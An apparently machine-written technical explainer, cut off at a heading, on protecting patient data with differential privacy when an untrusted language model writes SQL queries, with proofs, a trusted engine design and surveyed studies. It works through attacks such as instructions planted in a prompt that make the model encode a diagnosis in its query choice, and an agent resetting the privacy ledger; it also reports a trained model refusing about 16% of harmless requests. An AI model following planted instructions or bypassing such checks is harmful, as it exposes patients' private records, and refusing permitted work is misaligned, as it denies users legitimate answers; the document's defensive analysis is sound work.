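# Differential privacy when an untrusted language model writes the queries

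## Background: language models, private data and differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result of an analysis. Software usually meets this limit by adding random noise to a statistic before releasing it. The definition dates from 2006, and the US Census Bureau and several large technology companies have since used it in production. Text-to-SQL systems use a language model to turn a question in plain English into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They let people who cannot program query payrolls, sales records or hospital files.

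When records are sensitive, one way to combine a language model with differential privacy is to restrict the model to proposing queries. Separate trusted software, the engine, checks each proposal, runs it, adds the noise and tracks how much the answers have disclosed in total. This is meant to protect the people in the database even if the model makes mistakes, is tricked or is controlled by an attacker.

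### From a question to a query

A text-to-SQL model takes a question and a schema (the list of a database's tables and columns) and returns a query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the task with a question about how many orders came in during 2023. The model has to map "how many" to SQL's counting function and "in 2023" to a condition on the year column. The database then runs the query and returns the exact result to whoever asked.

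Now take a hospital analyst who asks how many patients over 60 received a certain drug last year. If the hospital keeps one table with a row for each prescription, a correct translation is short:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM prescriptions
WHERE age > 60 AND drug = 'X' AND year = 2025;
```

Suppose the exact answer to a counting query is 412. Counting queries are common in database work. In *Towards Practical Differential Privacy for SQL Queries*, Johnson, Near and Song (2017) collected 8.1 million real queries and found that most of the statistical ones were counts.

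An agent is a model that works over several steps, using earlier answers to choose its next query, so it repeats this loop many times. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, point out that there was one natural place for a chatbot's privacy filter, just before the final answer. An agent also handles generated queries, retrieved rows and notes in its own memory, and sensitive data can leak through any of them.

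### Why rules in the prompt are not enforcement

The easiest safeguard is to write the access rules into the model's prompt, the text it receives along with the question. But the prompt only affects how likely the model is to write a given query. If the model writes a forbidden query anyway, the prompt can't stop the database from running it.

Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, measured how often language models break data-access rules when writing queries. They attached one of four rules to every column of their test databases (a salary column, for instance, might appear only inside an average) and instructed the models to refuse where no permitted query existed. Although nobody tried to trick the models, Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, broke a rule on 20.41% of the 1,034 questions in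 one benchmark and 17.80% of the 1,534 in another. The researchers chose the rule assignment that was hardest on the models, so these rates are probably well above those in an ordinary deployment.

They tried three repairs. In the first, software spotted each violation and sent the query back with an explanation, up to three times. This left Opus 4.5 with violation rates of 0.48% and 5.02% on the two benchmarks. The second asked the model to verify its own query in a separate step, a procedure from *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025). On the first benchmark, it cut the violation rate of a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, from 30.66% to 12.96%. The rate fell to zero on all three open-weight models only with the third repair, in which software removed the forbidden column names from the words the model could produce at each position.

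Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, found the same weakness when permissions depended on the user's job. Across 53 databases, some models reasoned correctly that the user lacked permission but wrote the forbidden query anyway. Fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt helped little.

The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better than the ones in these tests. But even a low average failure rate would not protect a particular record from someone who keeps rephrasing the request until the model fails. In its list of risks for language-model applications, the security foundation OWASP likewise advises that authorization checks "must not be delegated to the LLM" and belong in deterministic, auditable software (*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*).

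### What two exact counts give away

Moving the rules into software does not fully protect patients, because the hospital analyst is allowed to ask for counts. Suppose the analyst knows that a female patient was born on 14 March 1951, and also knows her zip code. The first query is the one above, and it returns 412. The second is identical except that it excludes women with that birth date and zip code, and it returns 411. The difference shows that the woman received the drug. If the drug treats HIV, the analyst has also learned her diagnosis, even though each count covers more than 400 people.

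An attacker can identify people in a dataset even when it doesn't contain their names. The draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that sex, zip code and birth date together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. In 1997, she used those three facts to find the governor of Massachusetts in a set of medical records with the names removed.

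Simple rules don't prevent this. A rule against small counts would let both queries through. A rule against near-duplicate queries is harder to evade, but the analyst could ask for all patients on the drug, then for those aged 60 or under, then for various slices of the rest, and subtract at the end. GovTech's *Introduction & Core Concepts*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, notes that with older methods each new aggregate adds to the risk of reconstruction, so the data holder must reassess the total risk. Access-control research mostly doesn't address this problem. Miyamoto and colleagues exclude inference across several queries from their zero-violation result, and Fei and Yang exclude inference from permitted columns.

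*PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026), a system for running statistical queries on hospital notes and similar text, separates the question of who may ask from the question of what an answer may reveal. An access rule determines whether a researcher may ask about HIV patients at all. Even a researcher with permission should not get an exact answer if it could reveal whether a given patient is in the group.

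### The definition

Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one of them is the other with a single patient's entire data removed. Let M be a randomized computation, usually called a mechanism, that takes a dataset and produces an output. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

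The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Differential privacy is a property of the mechanism, not of any particular output, so a number such as 412 cannot itself be differentially private.

Epsilon limits how much the two probabilities can differ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, no output can be more than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with the woman's data as without it. Someone who starts out 50% sure that she is in the database can therefore end up at most 62% sure, however much they know about the other patients. At ε = 5, the same person could become 99% sure. Near and Darais report a rough consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20, where the protection depends much more on the circumstances.

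Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure. Near and Darais illustrate it with a mechanism that picks one person out of n at random and publishes that person's full record. This mechanism can pass the test once δ exceeds 1/n, so any positive δ should be far below 1/n. The hospital count does not need this allowance, so δ is zero throughout the example.

The privacy unit, which is what one removes to form a neighbouring database, matters as much as ε. Sadia and colleagues define neighbours as databases that differ by one row of a private table. This is the same as removing a patient when each patient has exactly one row. But a woman on a monthly repeat has twelve rows in the prescriptions table, and a guarantee for single rows would hide any one of her prescriptions but might still reveal that she takes the drug. Near and Darais recommend the whole individual as the default unit, and the hospital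 example follows them.

None of this prevents someone from inferring things about a person from facts about a group. If the statistics show that nearly all patients with some condition receive the drug, anyone who knows that the woman has the condition can guess that she receives it, and could have guessed this even if her records had never been in the database.

### Calibrating the noise

How much noise a query needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one privacy unit can change its exact answer:

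$$\Delta q=\max_{D\sim D'}\,|q(D)-q(D')| ,$$

where the maximum runs over all pairs of neighbours. Removing a patient changes a count of distinct patients by 1 or by nothing, so its sensitivity is 1. Had the model counted prescriptions instead, one patient could account for many of them. The engine would have to cap each patient's rows, at twelve say, and work with a sensitivity of 12.

The Laplace mechanism releases q(D) + η, where η is a random draw from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical peak around zero with density

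$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|\eta|/b},\qquad b=\frac{\Delta q}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof that this satisfies the definition takes one line. For any output y, the ratio of its density under D to its density under D′ is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{|y-q(D')|-|y-q(D)|}{b}\right)\le \exp\!\left(\frac{|q(D)-q(D')|}{b}\right)\le e^{\Delta q/b}=e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The first step uses the triangle inequality and the second uses the definition of sensitivity. Since the bound holds at every y, it holds for every set of outputs.

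For the hospital's question, a sensitivity of 1 and ε = 0.5 give a scale b of 2. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/2), which falls to 5% at t = 2 ln 20, or about 6. So in 95% of cases the analyst sees a number between 406 and 418, an error of at most 1.5%, which is small enough for most purposes. The noise does not shrink with the count, though, so on a ward where four patients received the drug, an error of up to 6 makes the answer close to worthless. Tightening ε to 0.1 would raise the scale to 10 and the 95% margin to 30. The version that counts prescriptions with a cap of twelve would have a margin of 72 even at ε = 0.5.

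The noise also weakens the two-count attack. When the analyst subtracts one noisy count from the other, the result is the true difference of 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 4.

### Repeated questions and later processing

An analyst who asks the same question a hundred times and gets fresh noise each time can average the answers. The average will typically miss the true answer, 412, by only about 0.3, which is close enough to reveal it. Differential privacy does not prevent this, but it quantifies the privacy loss. Under basic composition, if one mechanism satisfies (ε₁, δ₁)-DP and a second satisfies (ε₂, δ₂)-DP, releasing both outputs satisfies (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-DP. When both deltas are zero and the noise is independent, the epsilons add because the probability of seeing a given pair of answers is the product of the two probabilities, so the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply.

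A hundred answers at ε = 0.5 each add up to a total ε of 50, and a factor of e^50 is too large to give meaningful protection. To keep the bound meaningful, a data holder sets a maximum total in advance, called the privacy budget, and stops answering once the queries have used it up. Ten queries at ε = 0.1 each use up a budget of 1.

In the two-count attack, the total is 1.0. The woman's exposure comes entirely from the first query, since the second excludes her. The engine must still add both queries to the total, because every other patient's data can affect both counts and the engine cannot determine which patient the analyst is targeting.

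Post-processing does not weaken a differential privacy guarantee. If M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP and f is any function that does not use D again, then f(M(D)) also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. The output of f lands in a set T exactly when M's output lands in the set of values that f maps into T, and the definition already covers every set of M's outputs. If f makes random choices of its own, the argument holds for each outcome of those choices and so for their average. The engine can therefore round 409.3 to 409, and a language model can turn 409 into a paragraph, a chart or a wrong conclusion, without further privacy loss, as long as the model cannot look at the patients' records while doing so.

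### Who has to be trusted

Every DP guarantee comes with a threat model, a statement of which parties must behave well for the guarantee to hold. In the 2023 draft of a NIST guide, Near and Darais sort the common threat models by the trust they place in three parties: the data subjects, the curator who holds the data, and the consumers who receive results. They write that if a trust assumption fails in practice, the guarantee that depends on it is meaningless. NIST published the final version of the guide, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), as Special Publication 800-226.

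In the central model, a trusted curator holds the exact records and adds noise once, to the result, before releasing it to untrusted consumers. In the local model, nobody has to trust the curator, because each person adds noise to their own data before handing it over. Google and Apple have both collected data this way.

The local model is less accurate than the central model. Suppose 10,000 patients over 60 each report whether they received the drug, giving the true answer with probability 0.62 and the false one otherwise, which satisfies ε = 0.5. The hospital can correct for the false reports on average, but its estimate then has a standard deviation of about 200, against less than 3 in the central model. If the true count is 412, that error is too large for a useful estimate. Near and Darais also describe two intermediate arrangements, one that passes reports through partly trusted shufflers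 and one that computes on encrypted data, and judge both to be at an early stage.

The design uses the central model because a hospital already holds its patients' records. A language model does not clearly belong to any of the three parties, and the design groups it with the consumers, outside the trust boundary. This boundary separates trusted components, whose failure can break the privacy guarantee, from components whose failure cannot. A good design keeps the trusted components few and small.

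Near and Darais distinguish a one-off release of statistics from a system that answers questions as they come, and consider the second much harder to secure. The exact data has to stay available for as long as the system runs, the privacy budget has to cover questions nobody has foreseen, and a malicious analyst has time to look for the bugs that the software will inevitably contain. A text-to-SQL service is a system of this second kind.

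### One question through the system

The hospital analyst's question passes through seven steps.

1. **The question (untrusted).** The analyst types it in plain English. The engine assumes nothing about the analyst's motives.

2. **The proposed query (untrusted).** The model receives the question and the schema, but no patient records, and writes a query in a restricted language. It may misread the question, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in its input. Withholding the records matters at this step. As Sadia and colleagues observe, if the choice of query depends on the private data, the choice itself can leak, and it then needs differential privacy of its own.

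3. **The validator (trusted).** This part of the engine parses the proposal and rejects anything outside the permitted language. The engine then works out the sensitivity, here 1, from the query's own structure. It ignores any figure that the model may have supplied.

4. **The accountant (trusted).** This part of the engine keeps the record of the budget. If the hospital has allowed a total ε of 5 for the dataset and earlier answers have used 3, the new query brings the figure to 3.5 and may proceed. With 4.8 already spent, the accountant would refuse it.

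5. **Execution with noise (trusted).** The engine runs the query on the real records and gets 412. It draws a noise value of scale 2, say −2.7, and adds it. The number 412 never leaves the engine.

6. **The answer (trusted until its release).** The engine rounds 409.3 and sends out 409, together with the 95% margin of 6. The margin depends only on the sensitivity and on ε, so publishing it reveals nothing about the patients. Once the answer is out, the hospital has to assume that anyone may see it.

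7. **The explanation (untrusted).** The model puts the answer into a sentence for the analyst.

A careless or hostile model can mislead the analyst at the second step, for example by proposing a query for the wrong year, or at the seventh, by reporting 409 as 490. The analyst may then believe something false about the hospital, but the bound on what anyone can learn about a single patient does not change. An interface can help the analyst catch some of these errors by showing the accepted query and the engine's number next to the model's sentence.

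## Why the guarantee does not depend on the model

A model that writes careless or malicious queries cannot weaken the limit on what anyone can learn about a single patient. The proof is a few lines long and covers an agent that sends hundreds of queries as well as a model that sends one. The hospital has to make sure the proof's assumptions hold.

### The model as an arbitrary function

The proof assumes nothing about the model's competence or motives. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, describes the adversary as a "computationally unbounded, probabilistic interactive function". Such an adversary can use any rule to choose its next query from the messages so far, including rules that use random numbers or that no computer could run in practice. An interactive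 system satisfies the paper's definition only if the bound holds against every such rule.

A language model that proposes queries is one of these rules. Its inputs are the analyst's question, the schema, any public documents and the noisy answers to earlier queries. If an attacker plants instructions in a document, that changes a public input. If someone has tampered with the model's training, the hospital is running a different rule. The bound holds in both cases. It also holds for a model far more capable than any today, and against an attacker who already knows every other patient's records.

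### How the query choices cancel

Let x stand for the public inputs, qᵢ for the i-th query and aᵢ for the engine's answer to it. The history hᵢ₋₁ consists of all queries and answers before step i. Given x and the history, the model proposes qᵢ with some probability πᵢ. The engine, running on dataset D, then returns aᵢ with probability p_D. The probability of a whole transcript t = (q₁, a₁, …, q_k, a_k) is the product of these terms:

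$$\Pr[T(D)=t]=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(q_i\mid x,h_{i-1})\;p_D(a_i\mid q_i,h_{i-1}).$$

Now replace D with its neighbour D′, which lacks the woman's data. The answer terms change, because the engine computes its answers from the data. The query-choice terms stay the same, because the model works only from x and the history, and both are fixed once t is fixed. In the ratio they cancel:

$$\frac{\Pr[T(D)=t]}{\Pr[T(D')=t]}=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_D(a_i\mid q_i,h_{i-1})}{p_{D'}(a_i\mid q_i,h_{i-1})}\;\le\;\prod_{i=1}^{k}e^{\varepsilon_i}=\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i\Big).$$

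Each remaining factor is the guarantee for a single answer, which the engine enforces through the noise. If the model would never write one of the queries in t, the transcript has probability zero under both datasets and there is nothing to bound. Adding up over all the transcripts in a set S gives the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0. (Laplace noise is continuous, so strictly the answer terms are densities and the sum is an integral.)

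The accountant enforces the budget ε, so the ε values of the individual queries add up to at most ε in every possible transcript. Dwork and colleagues prove that this sum bounds the total privacy loss for a curator that works this way, even if the number of queries isn't fixed in advance. Rogers, Roth and colleagues prove in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) that the bound still holds when each query's ε depends on earlier answers.

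A refusal is also part of the transcript, but it adds no privacy loss if the engine decides whether to refuse using only the query and the ledger, since the refusal is then equally likely under D and D′. Dwork and colleagues point out in the original 2006 version of their paper that the user could work out such a refusal without the server's help.

When the deltas are positive, the ratio argument no longer works as it stands, but basic composition still holds. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) states this for an attacker with more control than the hospital's model has. At every step, the attacker sees all earlier outputs and then chooses the query, the mechanism and the pair of neighbouring databases. The mechanisms must be differentially private, their noise must be independent each time, and the attacker must not know which of the two databases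 is in use.

The query choices cancel even though an agent's later queries depend on the data. Suppose an agent asks for the number of patients over 60 on the drug, at ε = 0.5. If the noisy answer is 412 or more, it next asks for a breakdown by ward; otherwise it asks for one by age. The true count is 412 with the woman's data and 411 without. The agent asks about wards with probability 0.50 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, so its second query carries information about her. But the ratio between those probabilities is e^0.5, and the accountant has already recorded 0.5 for the first answer. Anyone who has seen that answer and knows the agent's rule can predict the second query, so the choice reveals nothing more about her.

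Kairouz and colleagues also express the bound as a limit on guessing. Suppose an attacker controls the model, wants to know whether the woman is in the database, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that she is. With a total ε of 0.5, the attacker will detect her at most 8.2% of the time when she is there, whatever queries the model writes. The limit rises to 13.6% with a total of 1, and to 99.4% with a total of 5, the hospital's whole budget in the earlier example, which leaves her almost no protection. The proof shows that the model cannot raise the bound, but the hospital still has to choose a budget small enough to protect her.

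### What the hospital has to get right

**The model sees no raw data.** The query-choice terms cancel only if the model follows the same rule under D and D′, so no raw data can enter its prompt, memory or weights. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on patient records, removing the woman's records could produce a different model. An attacker who hears her diagnosis from a neighbour and types it into the prompt does not break the condition, because the prompt would be the same if the hospital had never held her records.

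**Every output passes through the engine.** Any information that depends on the data and leaves the system adds another factor to the product, and only the engine keeps these factors small. An agent that also had an ordinary database connection could fetch the exact count. The result 412 has probability 1 with the woman's data and 0 without it, so the ratio is infinite. Error messages and response times can leak information in the same way.

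**The engine sets the privacy unit and the noise.** Suppose the model counts prescriptions instead of patients, and the engine accepts the model's claim that the sensitivity is 1. At ε = 0.5 the engine adds noise of scale 2, but a woman with twelve prescriptions shifts the count by 12. Including her data can then change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to e^(12/2), or about 400, while the ledger records a privacy loss of 0.5. Even with the correct sensitivity, a model that could set the random number generator's seed could calculate the noise and subtract it. The model may request a particular ε, as long as the engine calculates the noise and counts that ε against the privacy budget.

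**The model cannot alter or bypass the ledger.** If an agent can reset the ledger, or get a new budget by opening a new session, each answer still has the right noise but the sum of the epsilons has no limit. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent taken over by prompt injection could then average the noise away by repeating one question. The paper's proposed system, RootGuard, adds noise to each private value once and reuses the result. The hospital's engine could also reuse stored answers for repeated queries, but it would still need the ledger for new ones.

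### Two harmless queries and one diagnosis

The first condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose a developer puts the woman's row into the model's prompt to show what the table looks like. An attacker has also planted an instruction there to query the number of patients who had a flu vaccination (query A) if the row shows an HIV diagnosis, and the number who had an eye test (query B) otherwise. Both queries are ordinary counts, so the validator accepts either, the engine adds the right noise and the accountant records a privacy loss of 0.5.

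With the woman's data in the database, the model asks query A with probability 1. Without it, the prompt shows the row of some other patient, who does not have HIV, and the probability is 0. Let S be the set of all transcripts that begin with query A. The definition requires

$$1=\Pr[T(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta ,$$

which holds only if δ is 1, and a δ of 1 allows any leak whatever. The attacker learns the diagnosis from the query and can ignore the answer.

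Hiding the text of the query would not help much, because the answer can reveal which query ran. If 9,000 patients had the vaccination and 400 had the eye test, noise of scale 2 is too small to hide which count was returned. Rejecting the query does not help either, because the rejected proposal is part of the transcript and reveals the diagnosis before the privacy accountant records any loss. A single choice from a list of 1,024 harmless queries can encode ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, and a short series of choices can encode a whole record.

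The leak can also occur without an attacker. Suppose an honest model issues query A 90% of the time after seeing the woman's row and 50% of the time after seeing someone else's, and otherwise issues query B. Query B is then five times as likely without her data (50%) as with it (10%). A factor of 5 corresponds to an ε of 1.6, over three times what the accountant recorded for the answer.

### Sample rows, value lookup and retries

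Developers of text-to-SQL systems have good reasons to show the model some data. For example, the model can learn from a few sample rows whether the database stores a diagnosis as "HIV", "positive" or 1. But a query that uses a value from a sample row can reveal what was in the row.

Value lookup has a similar purpose. Software searches the columns for words from the question so that the model can write a value exactly as the database stores it. Suppose an analyst asks about a rare drug that only one patient takes. The lookup finds the drug only if that patient's records are in the database. If it finds nothing, the model may try another name or tell the analyst that no such drug exists, and either response reveals that the patient's records are absent.

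Retrying a query based on its exact result also leaks information. *MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) runs a draft query on the real database, then has a small language model on the user's own computer use the result to correct remaining errors. If a model rewrites every query that returns nothing, a query it leaves unchanged shows that at least one patient matched. Running the model locally does not solve this, because the final query and its answer are still released.

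Other systems write many candidate queries and score them by execution agreement, which favours candidates whose results match. Sadia and colleagues describe this as the usual scoring method in text-to-SQL systems that search through alternative queries. Suppose some candidates count patients and others count prescriptions. Their results all match if every patient has exactly one prescription, but a single patient with two makes the counts differ, which may change the query the system selects. Sadia and colleagues instead score the candidates on differentially private synthetic data.

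The hospital can replace most of these aids with public material. It can invent the sample rows and take drug names from a national catalogue rather than from its own records. The model can safely retry after errors that depend only on the query and the schema, such as a misspelled column name. The hospital must produce any aid that depends on the patients' data through the engine, which adds noise and subtracts the privacy loss from the budget.

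### The same argument for traffic cameras

*BR-MoE* (Rezaei, 2026) uses the same argument for a system that publishes text reports from traffic cameras. Four programs turn short video clips into figures on vehicles, pedestrians, road signs and weather. At each reporting time, a controller trained by trial and error decides which figures to release and how much of the privacy budget to allocate to them. Its only inputs are public requests, earlier noisy figures, the remaining budget and the time. A separate filter enforces the overall budget.

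Two videos count as neighbours if they differ in at most K clips. Given the same history, the controller's next action has the same probability for both videos. Only the noisy figures can therefore make a history more likely under one video than the other, and the filter keeps their epsilons within the budget. Rezaei trusts the camera processor and the filter but not the controller, and the proof would also work for any other controller with the same inputs. The guarantee is narrower than the hospital's because it protects events of limited length, not everything a person does in front of the camera.

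BR-MoE builds on an earlier system in which a network uses the image itself to set each program's weight. Rezaei plans to include a controller that receives raw video features as a deliberately unsafe comparison, and excludes it from the guarantee. If that controller released the pedestrian figure only when a certain person walked past, the release would reveal that person's presence, just as the choice between two queries revealed the diagnosis.

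The paper supports the privacy argument but provides no evidence that a learned controller produces better reports, because Rezaei has not run any experiments and the performance figures are placeholders. A poor controller can make the reports useless without weakening anyone's privacy. For example, if the controller spreads an ε of 0.4 evenly over the four programs, the noise on the pedestrian figures has a scale of 8, even though the system caps those figures at a total of 6. If it uses the whole 0.4 for the pedestrian figures, the scale falls to 2.

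### Training the model to refuse

A different approach is to teach the model to recognize dangerous questions, as *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does with small open-weight models. The model receives the schema, a list of restrictions in plain English, the earlier questions with their queries, and the new question. It reasons about whether an answer would reveal something restricted, given everything the user has already asked. Then it either refuses or writes the query.

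Real examples of such attacks are scarce, so Liu and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, generate them from synthetic databases and nine attack patterns. One pattern, the complement query, resembles the two-count subtraction that exposed the hospital's patient. The team also made harmless versions of the attacks by changing the query each one depended on. Each example came with written reasoning about safety and the SQL.

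The small model first learned to imitate the examples. It then trained on pairs of answers, one good and one bad, using a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method. When a bad answer had only one fault, either in the safety judgment or in the SQL, software replaced its correct part with the matching part of the good answer. The two answers then differed only where the bad one was wrong, so the training targeted the error more precisely.

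Liu and colleagues measured how often models correctly judged whether a request was safe. On ShieldSQL, their own set of 540 multi-step conversations, training raised Llama 3 8B's score from 52.4% to 84.6%. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model without this training, scored 79.4%. The small model scored 77.8% with ordinary DPO and 68.1% without the written reasoning. On SecureSQL, an earlier benchmark of 932 cases, its score rose only from 54.9% to 64.4%. The same process produced ShieldSQL and the training data, so the SecureSQL result is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar attacks.

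In the proof, this training changes the query-choice terms and leaves the answers exact. If the model wrongly accepts one query, the ratio for that answer can be infinite. On ShieldSQL, the trained Llama model caught 96% of the complement queries, but an attacker who can rephrase the question needs only one query to get through. The model also refused about 16% of the harmless requests. Newer models would probably do better on both measures.

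Liu and colleagues reject differential privacy because noise makes the answers less accurate. That loss matters to a doctor who needs one patient's exact dose and cannot use a noisy count. For statistics, the hospital could put a model trained this way in front of the engine, where it might stop some bad requests before they use any privacy budget, but the guarantee would be the same without it.

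### Hiding the question from the model's provider

Many hospitals would use a model that runs on another company's servers. That company would then see the schema and the question, which may itself be sensitive, for instance if it names a patient. Differential privacy does not protect the question, because the proof treats it as public.

In MaskSQL, a small local model finds the sensitive words in the question, and software replaces them with symbols before anything is sent to the remote model. In an example by Abedini and colleagues, a question about HIV-positive patients at a New York hospital becomes "How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2?" The remote model writes a query in the same symbols, and local software restores the names.

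On 300 difficult questions, this method produced a correct query 55.66% of the time. The remote model, GPT-4.1, was correct 75.66% of the time when it saw the questions unmasked, and the best method that used only small local models was correct 50.66% of the time. The masking covered only 61.36% of the sensitive words, and GPT-4.1 could guess about a quarter of the masked words.

In *Ask Safely*, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2025) use a similar method for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. The provider receives the graph's schema and a masked question. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.9% on 503 types of question about films. No sensitive words reached the provider, but the dataset already marked those words, which made them easy to mask. A second language model guessed none of the masked words correctly, but Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot say they cannot fully rule out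 such inferences.

Both systems return exact results to the user, so neither would stop an analyst from subtracting one count from another. The hospital could combine masking with the engine. Masking would hide some of the question from the provider, and the engine's noise would protect patients from anyone who sees the answers, including the provider if its model writes the explanation.

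## The query language and the validator

The privacy proof assumes that the engine adds enough noise to every answer, so the engine must bound each query's sensitivity. It must do this from the query and the schema alone, because noise that depended on the patients' records could itself reveal something about them. No general method can bound the sensitivity of arbitrary programs, and many queries in full SQL have no useful bound. The model therefore writes in a smaller language, and the validator rejects any query whose sensitivity the engine could not bound.

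### What makes a sensitivity computable

Every query has to end in an aggregate, such as a count or a sum with a cap on each patient's contribution, because the engine cannot usefully add noise to a list of patient numbers.

The steps before the aggregate matter as much to a query's sensitivity as the aggregate itself. Suppose the model writes a query that counts the patients older than the oldest patient on drug Y. If the oldest patient on Y is a woman of 75 and the next oldest is 62, removing her records lowers the cut-off by 13 years, and everyone else aged 63 to 75 enters the count. One patient's data can change the answer by thousands. The language should contain only operators whose effect on sensitivity someone has worked out in advance, which rules out most nested queries like this one.

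The hospital also has to declare the privacy unit by marking the column in each table that identifies the patient. Without that, the engine can't distinguish a count of patients from a count of prescriptions. Joins, which combine rows from two tables, must be restricted. A join on the patient number links a patient's rows only to each other, but a join on the ward links them to the rows of everyone else on the ward.

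Finally, the language should not let the model supply its own functions. Such a function could write to a file whenever it came across a certain patient's row, and no amount of noise on the final count would help. (Running arbitrary programs safely takes different methods, which a later section covers.)

### PINQ and stability factors

*Privacy Integrated Queries* (McSherry, 2009) describes PINQ, a system that meets most of these requirements. Analysts write programs in C#, a general-purpose programming language, and access the data through PINQ's version of LINQ, an SQL-like extension of C#. The prototype had only 613 lines of code, so little code had to be trusted.

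PINQ separates transformations from aggregations. A transformation filters, regroups or combines records and returns a protected dataset that the analyst cannot read. Only an aggregation releases anything, and it always adds noise.

Each transformation has a stability factor. Write |A ⊕ B| for the number of records that appear in one of the datasets A and B but not in the other. A transformation T is c-stable if, for all A and B,

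$$|T(A)\oplus T(B)|\le c\,|A\oplus B| .$$

If an aggregation M satisfies ε-DP, then applying M after T satisfies cε-DP with respect to the original records. The proof applies the two definitions in turn:

$$\Pr[M(T(A))\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon|T(A)\oplus T(B)|}\Pr[M(T(B))\in S]\le e^{c\varepsilon|A\oplus B|}\Pr[M(T(B))\in S].$$

A filter has a factor of 1, because removing one record from the input removes at most one from the output. This holds for any condition, even one that tests a diagnosis. Grouping has a factor of 2, because removing a record can make one group disappear and a slightly different one take its place. The factors of successive operations multiply, so a count requested at ε = 0.1 after two groupings subtracts 0.4 from the privacy budget.

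An ordinary join has no finite factor, since one record can match any number of others. PINQ groups each table by the join key and then pairs the groups, which limits the factor to 2. The drawback is that each key produces only one output record, however many rows matched. This makes no difference when the key is unique in both tables, as it often is when linking identifiers.

McSherry's definition protects single records, but one patient can have many. Suppose a hospital groups prescriptions by patient and counts the groups. For a woman with twelve prescriptions, the general rule gives a sensitivity of 24, which is 12 records times a factor of 2. But removing all her rows removes only one group. The engine should therefore be configured with the privacy unit, here the column that identifies the patient, so that it can use a sensitivity of 1 and add a 24th of the noise.

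To get a separate count for every zip code, the analyst has to supply the list of codes, and PINQ returns a noisy count for each one, including those with no patients. If PINQ took the list from the data, a rare code would appear in the results only when someone who lived there was in the database.

PINQ lets analysts write their own functions, for example inside a filter. McSherry notes that a mischievous analyst could use such a function to send data out by another route, or to signal through an error or an endless loop. PINQ tries to rewrite each function in a subset of C# that McSherry "believed" to be safe, and refuses the query if it can't. When the queries come from a model that may be hostile, it is simpler not to allow user functions.

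### Four forms for the model's output

The hospital can let the model express a query in several ways, which differ in how many questions they cover and how much the validator must check.

| Form | What the model writes | What it can express | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | A template's name and a few values | Questions the hospital foresaw | The type and range of each value |
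| Typed plan | A structured list of operations | Any permitted combination of them | Each operation and how they combine |
| Semantic-layer query | Names of concepts such as "patients treated" | Whatever staff have defined | The names, and every definition behind them |
| SQL subset | SQL text | The widest range | Syntax, aliases, nesting, joins and dialect |

Staff can work out a template's sensitivity by hand before anyone uses it, but an analyst with a new question has to wait until someone writes another template.

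A typed plan is more flexible. For the hospital's question about patients over 60 on a certain drug, the model could write this in JSON, a common format for structured data:

```json
{
  "measure": "count_patients",
  "filters": [
    {"column": "age",  "op": ">", "value": 60},
    {"column": "drug", "op": "=", "value": "X"},
    {"column": "year", "op": "=", "value": 2025}
  ]
}
```

The query language has no field for a nested query or a function, so the validator doesn't need to check for one. DPella, a small language for differentially private queries, has a similar structure. A query consists of any number of transformations followed by exactly one measurement, which can be a count, a sum, or either of these repeated for each group. DPella's *Compilation of Examples* translates ten queries about hospital staff into SQL. The compiler calculates the noise scale before the query runs. It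 uses 10 for a count of employees and 400 for their total days of accumulated holiday. If ε is the same for both, each employee can contribute up to 40 days to the total.

In a semantic layer, staff define business terms once and link them to tables and joins, so the model only has to pick the right terms. The layer can hide a privacy problem, because a metric with a simple name may depend on a join that repeats each patient's rows many times. The engine has to derive the sensitivity from the metric's definition and recalculate it whenever someone edits that definition.

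A subset of SQL covers the most questions, and models are trained on a great deal of SQL. But the same query can be written in many ways in SQL, and the validator has to analyse every form it accepts. DPSQL+, described in the next section, accepts a subset of SQL defined by syntax rules. For a hospital starting from scratch, a typed plan is probably the better choice, since it covers most counting questions and the engine generates all the SQL.

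### Bounded semantic planning

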